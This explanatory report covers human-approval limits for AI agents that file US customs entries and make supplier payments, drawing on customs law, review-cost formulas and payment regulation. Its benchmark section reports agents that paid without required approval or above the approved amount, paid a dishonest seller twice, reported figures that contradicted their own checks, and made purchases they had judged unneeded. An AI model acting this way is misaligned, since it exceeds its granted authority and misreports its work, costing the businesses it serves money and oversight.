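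A paper customs entry must be signed. For electronic entries, the importer of record or its agent certifies each transmission as true and correct to the best of its knowledge and belief, and the transmission binds the importer as a signed document would. Because the importer of record can be a company, the statute does not require a named individual to sign each entry.

No customs statute or regulation defines reasonable care precisely, but the U.S. Code specifies who must prove it. In a penalty case based on negligence, the government must prove the false statement, and the importer must then prove that it did not result from negligence.

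A broker has its own duty of "responsible supervision and control". The regulations define this as the degree of supervision needed to ensure that the broker's customs work is done properly, according to the text reproduced on the legal site Lexaris. The broker must also employ enough licensed people for the difficulty of the work, and the authorities may consider how it trains and instructs its staff, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. These rules were written for human clerks, but a broker that files whatever its AI tool produces would have trouble showing that it supervised the work.

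A customs broker acts under a power of attorney from the importer. In January 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ruled on a foreign online platform that connected importers with brokers and offered AI tools without holding a broker's license. Finn (2026) explains in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* that the importer and the broker must execute the power of attorney directly, not through the platform. An AI agent that signs up brokers for an importer could face the same objection if an outside company operates it.

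The ruling's implications for software suppliers matter more. Only a licensed broker may conduct "customs business" for someone else, which includes preparing any part of a document intended for CBP. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, CBP objected to a tool that read shipping documents and filled in the entry. It allowed another tool to suggest the first six digits of a tariff code, which countries share, as long as the suggestion was not tied to an actual import. CBP found it unlawful to suggest the full eight or ten digits, which determine the US duty, to customers whose brokers filed through the platform.

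CBP noted in a 2017 ruling that a company needs no license to conduct customs business solely on its own behalf. An importer that runs the agent itself, on its own goods, should therefore not need one. It is less clear whether the agent's supplier does. In a 2022 ruling, CBP cited an earlier decision that an unlicensed company would be conducting customs business if it gave clients software that determined classifications. Selling a general-purpose agent seems different from selling finished tariff codes, but the boundary is unclear.

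Even the manufacturer of a part may break the law by providing its tariff code. Business Law Today's *Customs Business Confusion* points out that manufacturers usually know best what the goods are, but that CBP treats providing a code as customs business if the code might end up on an entry. The importer's agent will probably find a code on many suppliers' invoices. It is safer to instruct the agent to use the invoice as evidence of what the part is and have the importer or its broker choose the code.

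From 5 January 2027, every entry must also include a declaration of whether the importer of record is US or foreign, and whether a broker is acting as importer of record for someone else, according to Crowell & Moring's *CBP Announces Heightened Foreign Importer Requirements Effective January 5, 2027* (2026). Incorporation in the United States is not enough to qualify as a US importer. Mayer Brown's *CBP Issues Interim Final Rule Restricting Foreign Importers Of Record* (2026) explains that a broker must review records that prove a client's status before declaring it, and the status can change from year to year. A broker's penalty can be as high as the domestic value of the goods, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *All U.S. Importers, Brokers To Be Impacted By CBP’s Interim Final Rule* (2026). An agent that copies last year's answer onto each new entry could repeat a false declaration hundreds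 of times.

### Where the law requires a personal signature

The law already makes a human responsible for every official filing, whatever the amount, but it does not always require a human to sign.

| Filing | Who vouches for it | May someone else, or software, enter the signature? |
|---|---|---|
| US patent paper | The person who signs | No |
| Certification of a listed company's accounts | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Nobody may sign on their behalf |
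| US federal court paper | An attorney of record, or a party without a lawyer | Yes, through the lawyer's account and with the lawyer's authorization |
| US corporate tax return filed through a tax firm | An authorized officer | Yes, after the officer signs the authorization |
| Electronic US customs entry | The importer of record or its authorized agent | The entry needs a certification but no personal signature |

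None of these duties applies only above a certain amount. A lawyer must check the citations even in a dispute over $500. Customs law has value limits, but they mostly affect the kind of entry an importer makes.

Patent, court and tax filings all require an individual to have looked at the document, while customs law requires an accountable filer who took reasonable care. An importer could argue that it took reasonable care by testing its agent, having an expert approve the code for each part once, and letting the agent reuse those codes on routine shipments. This seems a fair reading of the statute, and human brokers also work from lists of approved codes. The argument is much less persuasive if the agent picks the code for a part that nobody at the company has classified before.

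The tax return must therefore go to the finance director every time. She has some freedom with customs entries, but she must be able to defend how she uses it.

### When signing becomes a formality

A signature is useful only if the signer reads the document, and many don't. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means. An agent that produces more documents in less time will presumably make this worse. On this view, a signature rule gives companies somebody to blame but does little to make filings accurate.

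Courts have at least refused to accept the formality as an excuse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces a New York decision sanctioning a lawyer who signed two briefs containing fabricated citations. She said she usually checked each case by hand. The judge found it obviously false that she had done so here, since a check would have exposed the citations at once. He ordered her to pay $2,500, even though she never explained where the citations came from.

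In Louisiana, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer, who had been warned about the draft, asked the chatbot Claude to fix the quotations, though the same kind of tool had produced them. He filed the result without reviewing it, The Straits Times reported. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

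Extra reviewers don't help if each one assumes another did the checking. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois state case in which a partner drafted part of a brief with ChatGPT, knowing that other partners would review it. They reviewed it, but the lead lawyer said he had not considered checking the cases part of his final review. The firm's policy had required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously", but the opposing side identified 14 places where the cited cases did not support the text. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafter $10,000.

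Receiving a brief late is also a weak defence. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach over one brief with AI-generated citations and imposed $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine him. Muyskens (2026), in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*, reports that a Massachusetts judge refused to reconsider an order that made a lawyer pay fees and removed him from the case.

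Under these decisions, a person who signs a filing without reading it is still responsible for it, which answers the legal half of the objection. The decisions don't show that punishment makes people read what they sign. Charlotin's list grew by more than a third between June and October 2026, despite years of publicity, and many of the fines are small compared with the cost of a lawyer's time.

The court cases also make errors in filings look easier to catch than they often are. The opposing side has every reason to look up each citation in a brief, and the judge may do so too. Most customs entries and tax returns have no opposing party to check them. An error in a customs entry can go unnoticed for years, so the importer has to build the check into its own approval step.

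### A wrong tariff code

Suppose the importer files its own US customs entries as the importer of record. Its agent prepares an entry for $60,000 of machine parts and chooses a code with a 2% duty, when the correct code carries 8%. An employee approves the entry without reading it, and the company pays $1,200 in duty instead of the $4,800 it owes.

The company owes the missing $3,600 whether or not it was careless. The penalty depends on how careless it was. The U.S. Code sets these maximums, applied here to the example:

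| Fault | If the wrong code left the duty $3,600 short | If both codes carried the same duty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $7,200 | $12,000 |
| Gross negligence | $14,400 | $24,000 |
| Fraud | The domestic value of the goods | The domestic value of the goods |
| Negligence or gross negligence that the importer disclosed in time | Interest on the $3,600 | Nothing |

As the last column shows, a material false statement that costs the government nothing can lead to a higher penalty than one that costs it $3,600. This is because, when no duty is lost, the cap is a percentage of the goods' value instead of a multiple of the lost duty. A company that sends an entry to a person only when the duty is large would miss this risk.

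The importer would struggle to prove that it was not negligent. Its own log records the employee's approval of the entry, and may show that she approved it within seconds. If the log shows that the whole team approved entries this quickly for months, a court might well consider gross negligence.

The statute excuses clerical errors and mistakes of fact unless they are part of a pattern of negligence. An electronic system's unintentional repetition of a clerical error doesn't count as such a pattern. These rules could protect the importer if the agent transposed two digits of a code that an expert had chosen. They probably wouldn't if the agent had the right description of the part but chose the wrong code, which is closer to a mistake of law. Fifty such entries in a year would leave $180,000 unpaid and raise the maximum penalty for negligence to $360,000.

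The employee can also be personally liable. The prohibition applies to any "person", and according to Great Lakes Customs Law's *19 USC 1592 Customs Penalties*, liability can reach officers, employees and agents. In *United States v. Trek Leather* (2014), a federal appeals court held a company's president personally liable for a penalty although he was not the importer of record. He had been closely involved in bringing in the goods. A junior employee who approved a filing on a screen is a much less likely target than the officer who designed a process in which nobody read the entries.

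If a broker had filed the entry under a power of attorney, the importer would still owe the duty and have to show reasonable care. To show that care, the importer could say that it had hired an expert and given the expert full and accurate information. The broker would have to explain how it supervised the work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the broker could not let an unlicensed outsider, such as the software's supplier, use its license or name for customs business.

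Recovering money from the supplier would be difficult. The $3,600 is hardly a loss, since the importer would have owed it under the correct code anyway. The penalty and the lawyers' fees are losses, but the supplier's contract probably caps its liability and instructs users to verify the output. The supplier would also argue that an employee approved the entry, and a court may be reluctant to make someone else pay a penalty for the importer's own negligence. The employee has no contract with the supplier. A broker that bought the software would have to rely on its own contract and would face much the same arguments.

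The importer has a better chance if the supplier promised accurate tariff codes in writing, or sold full codes as a service without the required license. Even then, the importer would have to connect the supplier's breach to the penalty.

Finding the error early is worth more than any of these claims. If the importer discloses the mistake before it learns of a formal investigation, and pays the missing duty within the time allowed, the penalty for negligence is only the interest on that duty. A monthly check of past customs entries can therefore remove most of the penalty for an error that the approver missed.

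## Set the monetary limit

A wrong customs entry can be expensive even when the goods cost little, but the amount of a supplier payment is a much better guide to its risk. If a company pays the wrong account, the most it can lose is about the amount it sent, whether that was $400 or $100,000. The finance director can therefore calculate a monetary limit from a few estimates instead of copying a round number from someone else's signing schedule.

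### The break-even amount

A review costs the same whether or not the payment turns out to be wrong. Its benefit depends on the amount *a*, the probability *p* that the payment is wrong, the share *r* of the amount that the company would never get back, and the share *d* of wrong payments that a reviewer catches. On average, reviewing a payment saves *a* × *p* × *r* × *d*. If one review costs *c*, it pays for itself when

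$$a \cdot p \cdot r \cdot d > c.$$

Dividing both sides by *p* × *r* × *d* gives the break-even amount, above which review is worth its cost:

$$a^* = \frac{c}{p \cdot r \cdot d}.$$

Suppose that a review at the importer takes ten minutes of an employee whose time costs $48 an hour, so that *c* is $8. The agent gets one payment in 500 wrong (*p* = 0.2%), the company loses half of the money in a wrong payment (*r* = 50%), and the reviewer catches four errors in five (*d* = 80%). Then

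$$a^* = \frac{8}{0.002 \times 0.5 \times 0.8} = \$10{,}000.$$

At $10,000, a review saves $8 on average, which is what it costs. At $2,500 it saves $2, and at $50,000 it saves $40.

The share lost is easy to misjudge. A regular supplier that receives the same payment twice will usually credit the second one against the next invoice, so the company loses little. Money that reaches a criminal seldom comes back. And if the agent overpays an invoice by 5%, only that 5% is at risk. The error rate also varies with the kind of payment, so one limit for everything is a compromise. The director could calculate several, keeping the cost of review at $8 and the share of errors caught at 80%:

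| Action | Assumed error rate | Assumed share lost | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a regular supplier | 0.2% | 50% | $10,000 |
| First payment after a supplier changes its bank details | 2% | 90% | About $560 |
| Order for standard parts that the importer can resell | 0.2% | 20% | $25,000 |
| Order for custom parts | 0.2% | 90% | About $5,600 |

A change of bank details is a common sign of invoice fraud, and on these figures a person should check almost every payment that follows one. The importer's existing $10,000 order limit is too low for standard bearings and too high for custom ones.

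### A month of payments

The agent pays 1,000 invoices a month, worth $3.24 million in total. As at most companies, a few large payments make up most of the money:

| Size of payment | Number | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 700 | $400 | $280,000 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 240 | $4,000 | $960,000 |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | 50 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Above $50,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

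With no review at all, the company would expect to lose $3,240 a month. Each possible limit costs and saves the following:

| Payments reviewed | Number of reviews | Cost | Expected saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | $8,000 | $2,592 | −$5,408 |
| Above $1,000 | 300 | $2,400 | $2,368 | −$32 |
| Above $10,000 | 60 | $480 | $1,600 | +$1,120 |
| Above $50,000 | 10 | $80 | $800 | +$720 |

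The $10,000 limit gives the best result because the 60 payments above it account for almost two-thirds of the money. The remaining expected loss is $1,640 a month, mostly from payments that nobody reviews. Reviewing those as well would cost another $7,520 and reduce the expected loss by $992.

Review can be worth the effort even for a net gain of $1,120 a month, because it can prevent rare, large losses that this average does not show. At the assumed error rate, the agent gets one of the ten largest payments wrong about once every four years, and the company then loses around $50,000. A business that could not absorb such a loss should review more payments than the formula indicates, since the formula uses the average loss and gives no extra weight to large losses.

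The result also depends heavily on the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch only 20%, the break-even amount rises to $40,000, and the $10,000 limit costs $480 a month to save $400. Under the formula, worse reviewing therefore leads to a higher limit and fewer reviews. That is right if nothing can make reviewers better, but the director should first find out why they miss errors, which often has to do with what the approval screen shows them. The first row of the table also probably overstates the benefit of reviewing everything, because somebody who checks 1,000 payments a month is unlikely to catch as large a share of the errors as somebody who checks 60.

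### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats errors as independent, which is often true of people's errors, but software tends to repeat a mistake. If an update makes the agent misread one supplier's invoice layout, it will probably misread every invoice from that supplier until somebody notices. The average error rate over a year might still be 0.2%, with nearly all the errors falling in one week.

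Fraud violates a different assumption, that the chance of an error does not depend on the limit. A criminal who learns that a person reviews every invoice above $10,000 will send invoices for $9,800. The importer must show sellers its order limit if it wants to rely on a mandate, but it has no such reason to disclose its payment limit and should keep that limit private.

The calculation also counts only the importer's own money. If the agent fails to pay a self-employed mechanic $900, the importer loses nothing, but the mechanic may be unable to pay rent. A payment sent to the wrong person can reveal who the company's customers are or what it pays its staff. A company can add an estimate of such harm to the amount at stake, but for wages and similar payments it seems simpler to set a lower limit and admit that the reason isn't financial.

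Besides taking ten minutes of an employee's time, review delays the payment, and a late payment can lose the company a discount or annoy the supplier. Approval can also weaken the company's claim for a refund, so when a reviewer misses an error, the company may lose a larger share of the money than it would have without review.

### Add a cumulative limit

A cumulative limit is a ceiling on the total that an agent may commit in a period without approval. It guards against repeated errors, which a limit on single payments can miss. Suppose a fault makes the importer's agent pay the same $9,000 invoice 200 times in an hour. Each payment is below the $10,000 limit, so no reviewer sees it, and $1.8 million leaves the account. A daily cap of $100,000 would stop the agent after the eleventh payment.

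The director bases the cap on what the agent normally spends without approval. The 940 monthly payments below $10,000 total $1.24 million, or an average of $62,000 on each of 20 working days. A daily cap of $100,000 leaves room for a busy day. But if the importer pays most of its suppliers at the end of the month, legitimate payments will hit the cap then, and staff will learn to approve the alerts without checking them. A higher cap on those days would avoid this.

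The daily cap does not catch errors that build up slowly. If the agent overpays by $30,000 a day, the daily total is about $92,000, which is under the cap, and the company has lost $600,000 by the end of the month. Caps for each supplier would help, because overpayments to a supplier that normally receives $15,000 a week would trigger an alert long before the company-wide total looked odd. Someone also has to compare the payments with suppliers' statements afterwards.

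Companies can enforce a cumulative limit in the payment system or by limiting the account's balance. Fireblocks, whose vaults hold digital currency for businesses, describes both methods in its documentation for customers whose agents make payments. Its agent software has no spending limit of its own, so the customer sets rules in the vault, including a maximum for each payment, an hourly or daily ceiling, a list of permitted recipients and a threshold for human approval. These rules still apply if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent.

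Fireblocks also advises customers to keep little money in the agent's vault and refill it on a schedule, because the agent can never spend more than the balance. The importer can do the same with an ordinary bank account that has no overdraft. If it moves $100,000 into the agent's account each morning and sweeps out whatever is left at night, the balance acts as the daily cap even if someone misconfigures the software. But legitimate payments will fail when the money runs out, so the larger payments that a reviewer approves should come from another account.

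One shared account also caps the combined spending of any sub-agents, since they all draw on the same $100,000.

### How often agents get money wrong

The assumed error rate of 0.2% is the least reliable number in the calculation. Recent tests cast doubt on it, though none measures exactly the error rate the formula requires.

The closest test, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), gave 12 AI models 80 small purchasing tasks each. The agents had to buy data from simulated sellers with a real digital currency, stay within a budget and report their expenses. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those failures (about 12% of all runs) included a payment or budget error. At that error rate, the importer's break-even amount would fall to about $160.

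Models differ widely around this average. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks with no payment or budget errors. When a dishonest seller asked for a second payment for data the agent already had, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same family, paid all nine times. A company that chooses an agent by brand, or lets its vendor switch to a cheaper model from the same family, could greatly change its error rate without knowing it.

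Even the best results do not confirm the importer's assumed error rate of 0.2%. An agent that makes no payment errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence, which would put the break-even amount near $540. It would take about 1,500 error-free payments in a row to support the 0.2% rate.

The test may also overstate the risk to an importer. About a third of the tasks were built around traps, whereas most of the importer's invoices come from suppliers it knows. The payments were tiny, often a tenth of a cent, and each model tried each task once. The researchers disclose that they work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the models used.

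Their most useful finding may be that duplicate payments and payments above the listed price were the main cause of 110 of the 175 failures. Ordinary software can catch both by comparing each invoice with past payments and with the price on the order. This check costs almost nothing per payment, so the importer can run it even on the $400 invoices that no reviewer will see. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend receipt and price checks before payment, and basing each model's spending authority on its measured performance.

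Harder financial work produces many more failures. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four leading models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. The models fully completed 34% to 55% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task. These figures don't measure payment errors alone, since an agent could also fail a task by losing a note in a file. In one payment task, Claude Opus 5.5 had authority to pay two suppliers instalments of $6,720 and $4,760. In five of its eight attempts, it paid the full balances of $19,200 and $13,600 instead, overpaying by $21,320 each time.

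The importer's $10,000 limit would have sent both of those payments to a reviewer and let the correct instalments through without one. It would not have helped in another task, where all four models charged a customer twice for the same fees of $137.80 and $206.40. They did so in 27 of 32 attempts. Human review is the wrong way to find errors this small and frequent.

Bank-World also tested whether agents respect approval limits. On nine tasks that required permission for a payment or similar action, agents carried out the action in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them. They acted without prior approval in 31, exceeded the approved amount in five, and paid $20.47 less than the approved amount in the other five. One agent read that its request was still pending and then transferred $51,800, although it had permission for only $43,650. The importer should therefore enforce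 its limit in the bank's system or the payment software. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. That seems right for the varied work he tested, but it doesn't clearly extend to a $400 invoice that software has already matched to an order.

Bookkeeping tests matter because an agent that misreads an invoice will pay the wrong amount. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks that accounting experts had written for ten fictional companies. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 58.6% on data entry, which includes posting suppliers' bills. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. Stronger models have come out since the July 2026 study.

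The agents in *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) had to find and report a single figure from scanned financial records. The two best succeeded in 64.8% and 60.0% of attempts. Many wrong answers were off by one digit, and agents tended to report the figure they had read even when their own check contradicted it. Scanned archives are harder to read than modern electronic invoices, but an importer that receives paper invoices from small manufacturers should treat them as a separate group with a higher error rate.

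Some mistakes come from the instructions rather than the figures. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, agents working with a two-weekly pay schedule entered the full monthly salary twice a month. The best agent solved only 59% of the harder tasks. *Anchor* (2026) describes a purchasing test in which an agent correctly established that the stock in hand covered the only order it should accept, then bought more anyway. An invoice for those goods would match its purchase order, so the importer would have to catch the error when the agent places the order.

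### Set the first limit without good data

Many proposed limits have no calculation behind them. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, sets out a detailed design for companies that run many agents, but leaves the amounts at which an agent must turn to a person "to be calibrated in future work". *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives an example in which an agent refers a $45,000 purchase order to a manager because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold, but the example doesn't justify that threshold. The importer's $10,000 comes from a formula, but the inputs are guesses, so it deserves only a little more trust.

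The importer's own records are the best source of better inputs, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose an auditor thoroughly checks the agent's first 1,000 payments and finds two errors. The director's best estimate of the error rate is still the 0.2% she assumed. But a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, so the break-even amount could be anywhere from $2,800 to $83,000.

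With so much uncertainty, it makes sense to start near the bottom of that range and raise the limit as evidence comes in. A $3,000 limit would cost more in reviewers' time than the formula's limit, perhaps a thousand dollars a month, but the extra reviews would also show how often the agent is wrong. After a major update to the model, the importer should return to the lower limit until it has new evidence.

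With the limit at $10,000, the company learns little about smaller payments unless it reviews a random sample of them. Checking one in twenty would mean 47 reviews a month at a cost of $376 and would save only about $50 on average, so the company would be spending roughly $326 a month to monitor the error rate. The sample would take years to confirm an error rate of 0.2%, but if a bad update pushed the rate to 5%, it would probably turn up an error or two within the first month. Random sampling also makes it harder for a criminal to avoid review by sending invoices just under the limit.

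### Splitting, bunching and inflation

Any fixed limit gives people a reason to stay just below it, and agents may do the same without any dishonest motive. If the director tells the agent to get $27,000 of bearings by Friday, and the system holds orders above $10,000, the agent may find that it can meet the goal with three $9,000 orders, none of which the system holds. Forbidding split orders won't prevent this unless the software checks for them.

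The best-known limit of this kind is the American rule that banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a federal crime. The report doesn't delay the transaction, so the rule isn't an approval threshold, but half a century of experience with it shows how a fixed limit works in practice.

To counter splitting, the rule requires banks to add together related cash transactions made on the same day. Some banks told GAO that this requirement was unclear, and some law enforcement agencies complained that large combined reports about unrelated people were useless to them. The importer would also have to decide which orders are related. It could treat all orders to one supplier within seven days as one order, which would catch the three orders of $9,000. This would also catch some innocent repeat orders, but a reviewer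 can clear those quickly. For payments, the importer should group by bank account rather than by supplier name, because a fraudster can invent several names for one account.

A lower limit still leaves people an incentive to split transactions to stay under it, and the government expects them to do so when it lowers a reporting threshold. In September 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) renewed an order that requires money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, FinCEN also encourages these businesses to report customers who seem to be keeping transactions below that amount.

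A company can look for splitting in its own payment data. Without splitting, the number of payments should decline fairly smoothly as amounts rise. If the importer finds 30 payments between $9,000 and $10,000 and only eight between $10,000 and $11,000, a person or an agent is probably responding to the limit. Economists call such a cluster bunching, and they look for it in public contracts, where an official can avoid an open competition by keeping a contract just under the value that requires one. Bunching alone doesn't prove wrongdoing, because suppliers have their own reasons to charge prices such as $9,950. The director should therefore compare the pattern with payments from the months before the limit existed.

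Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed limit. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that adjusting the threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Banks and other institutions filed about 167 million reports between the 2014 and 2023 fiscal years, and GAO found that law enforcement used only a small portion of them.

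In a separate report, GAO cites FinCEN's estimate that doubling the threshold would have reduced the number of reports in 2018 by 65%. Similarly, raising the importer's limit from $1,000 to $10,000 cuts the number of payment reviews by 80%.

In September 2026, the Treasury Secretary told a House committee that the department was working on higher anti-money-laundering thresholds that would take account of how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The threshold was still $10,000 at the time. Linking the limit to the length of the relationship makes some sense for a company's payments too, because a supplier that has sent correct invoices for ten years is less likely to send a forged one. But the risk returns as soon as the supplier's bank details change.

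The break-even formula makes it simple to adjust the limit for inflation. The limit is proportional to the cost of a review, so if reviewers' pay rises by 4% in a year and nothing else changes, the limit should also rise by 4%. The importer could adjust the limit and update its error rate every January.

### Strong customer authentication

European and British law already limits the value of payments that can go out without a person's involvement. Strong customer authentication requires a payer to prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The payer must also be aware of the amount and the payee, as Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains. A payer who reads the amount and payee on a phone and then confirms with a fingerprint is giving a basic form of prior approval.

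The law exempts small payments but counts them. The EU's technical standards of 2018 allow a payment provider to skip authentication for amounts up to a fixed sum, as long as either the total or the number of payments since the last authentication stays within a ceiling:

| Type of payment | Limit for one payment | Ceiling on the total | Ceiling on the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online and other remote payments | €30 | €100 | Five |
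| Contactless payments in shops | €50 | €150 | Five |

The UK has its own version of these rules, with amounts in pounds, and new EU payment laws may change the European figures.

The counters set a cumulative limit that resets when a person authenticates, not at midnight. An agent that runs out of its allowance can't wait until the next day for more, so a fault can't continue for a week unless somebody keeps confirming. The choice of counter matters a great deal for agents that make very small purchases. If an agent pays one cent for each piece of data, a counter based on the number of payments requires a person to authenticate after about five cents of spending, while a counter based on the total spent would allow 10,000 payments first.

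A separate exemption is close to the break-even formula because it also raises the limit as the error rate falls. A provider that analyses the risk of each payment as it happens may skip authentication for larger remote payments if its fraud rate is low enough. For cards, the standards allow up to €100 when fraud is at most 0.13% of the value of payments, up to €250 at 0.06%, and up to €500 at 0.01%. The formula would raise the limit faster, multiplying it by 13 as the rate falls from 0.13% to 0.01%, while the standards multiply it by five.

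The provider has to recalculate its fraud rate every quarter, and it loses the exemption if the rate stays too high for two quarters in a row. Few companies that use agents have a rule this strict. The importer could adopt a similar one that automatically lowers its limit to $3,000 whenever audits find more errors than the director assumed.

These exemptions fit agents better than the basic rule, which assumes that a person is present for each payment. Solicitors Journal suggests that a customer might authenticate once, when setting up the agent, or that the agent might use a stored credential from an earlier authentication. Either approach would satisfy the law only if it met the requirements in substance as well as form. A customer can also add a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries, after which payments to that payee need no further authentication.

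The trusted list is convenient for an importer that pays the same manufacturers every month, but it sets no limit on the amount. If the agent misreads an invoice for $9,500 as $95,000, a listed supplier receives the larger sum without anyone confirming it. The standards also let companies skip authentication when they pay through dedicated corporate systems that regulators consider equally secure. If an importer sends bulk payments through such a system, there may be no legal limit on the agent, only the limits the importer has set.

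## Set limits by the legal class of the action

The break-even formula never triggers review of an email, because an email has no amount. But an agent that writes to suppliers can lose more money with one sentence than with a $9,000 payment. Suppose a manufacturer delivers $80,000 of faulty bearings, apologizes, and asks the importer to confirm that the matter is closed. The importer's agent, told to clear its inbox, confirms. That reply may give up the importer's claim for breach of contract, because the Uniform Commercial Code lets a buyer do so in a signed record without getting anything in return, and an email can count as one.

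The agent could also attach the importer's cost list to a quotation, and a later email could not undo the disclosure. Or it could refuse someone credit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union heard a case about a phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

A classification limit depends on the kind of action, which avoids two problems with applying the formula to such harms. First, the finance director could put a price on them, since the claim over the bearings is worth up to $80,000, but software can't work out the amount at stake from the words "we consider this closed". Second, where a law requires a person to make a decision, that requirement applies however unlikely an error is.

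### Four tests for an action

The first test is whether the company can undo the action. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails outsiders. It adds that a change to a record may be hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation, such as a sale. If the importer's agent changes a supplier's bank details on Monday, anyone can undo the change in seconds before Tuesday's payment run uses them. The director should therefore classify a change by what it will trigger before anyone is likely to notice it.

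Companies can easily class too many actions as reversible. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, treats 60% of its internal IT requests as fully reversible, including password resets and access requests. Its agent completes these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An administrator can cancel a password, but if the agent reset it for an impostor, the impostor could easily copy the files it protects before the next audit.

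Next, the director should ask whether the action changes anyone's legal position, including the importer's own. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) limits its subject to systems with the power to create or discharge obligations. That includes a simple script that can move money but excludes a highly autonomous chatbot that cannot bind anyone. The distinction is useful to a director who would otherwise watch the cleverest system most closely. Gong's definition covers the email about the bearings but not the refused phone contract, because the refusal created no obligation. The director's test should therefore also cover decisions that deny people something they applied for.

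Some actions, such as filling in a US customs form for one of the importer's customers, need a license. A reviewer's approval is enough only if the reviewer holds that license.

The last test is whether the action uses restricted information. A company's correspondence with its lawyers is usually privileged, meaning an opponent in a lawsuit cannot demand to see it. Showing it to an outsider can forfeit that protection. In US federal litigation, a company that discloses it by accident keeps the privilege only if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. It would be hard for a company to show that it took reasonable steps if it gave an agent with an email account free access to its legal files.

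The rules are even stricter for information that a government has classified for security. A person must have a clearance and a work-related need to see it, so a manager cannot authorize giving it to an agent that runs on an uncleared supplier's servers.

Keeping most restricted information out of the agent's reach works better than having a person approve each use. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, runs a payroll agent that never receives salaries or bank details. The agent works with reference codes, while protected hardware holds the data and blocks any transfer above a ceiling that the human resources director sets each month.

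The agent may not take any action that requires a license nobody involved holds, or that uses information it must not have. An action that changes a legal position needs prior approval, unless a person has already approved its terms, as with an order within the monetary limit. For everything else, later review is enough if the company can undo an error before it does harm. If even an unnoticed error would do little harm, the action can be automatic.

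### What European law requires by category

Several European laws already settle by category when a person must be involved, but few of them require approval before the action.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies whole systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The classification doesn't depend on the amount of money involved, so a program that ranks applicants for a minimum-wage job is on the list and an agent that pays million-dollar invoices is not. Credit assessment counts only if it concerns a natural person, which includes a sole trader but not a limited company.

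Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk class because they do only minor work. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* mentions narrow procedural tasks and improvements to work that a person has already completed. Converting résumés to a standard layout would probably qualify, but ranking the applicants would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's website. The provider assesses its own system and must document the assessment. It must also register the system even if it concludes that the exemption applies, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

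The importer could come under these rules by accident. A deployer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider under the law, with all the provider's duties. The importer might become one by asking the invoice agent to rank job applicants in the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the amended text of the Act's provision on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It doesn't require them to approve each decision. If an agent sends a rejection letter as soon as it has ranked an applicant, the overseer can't stop the letter in time. Oversight must also suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could argue that such an agent needs prior approval, though the article doesn't state that requirement.

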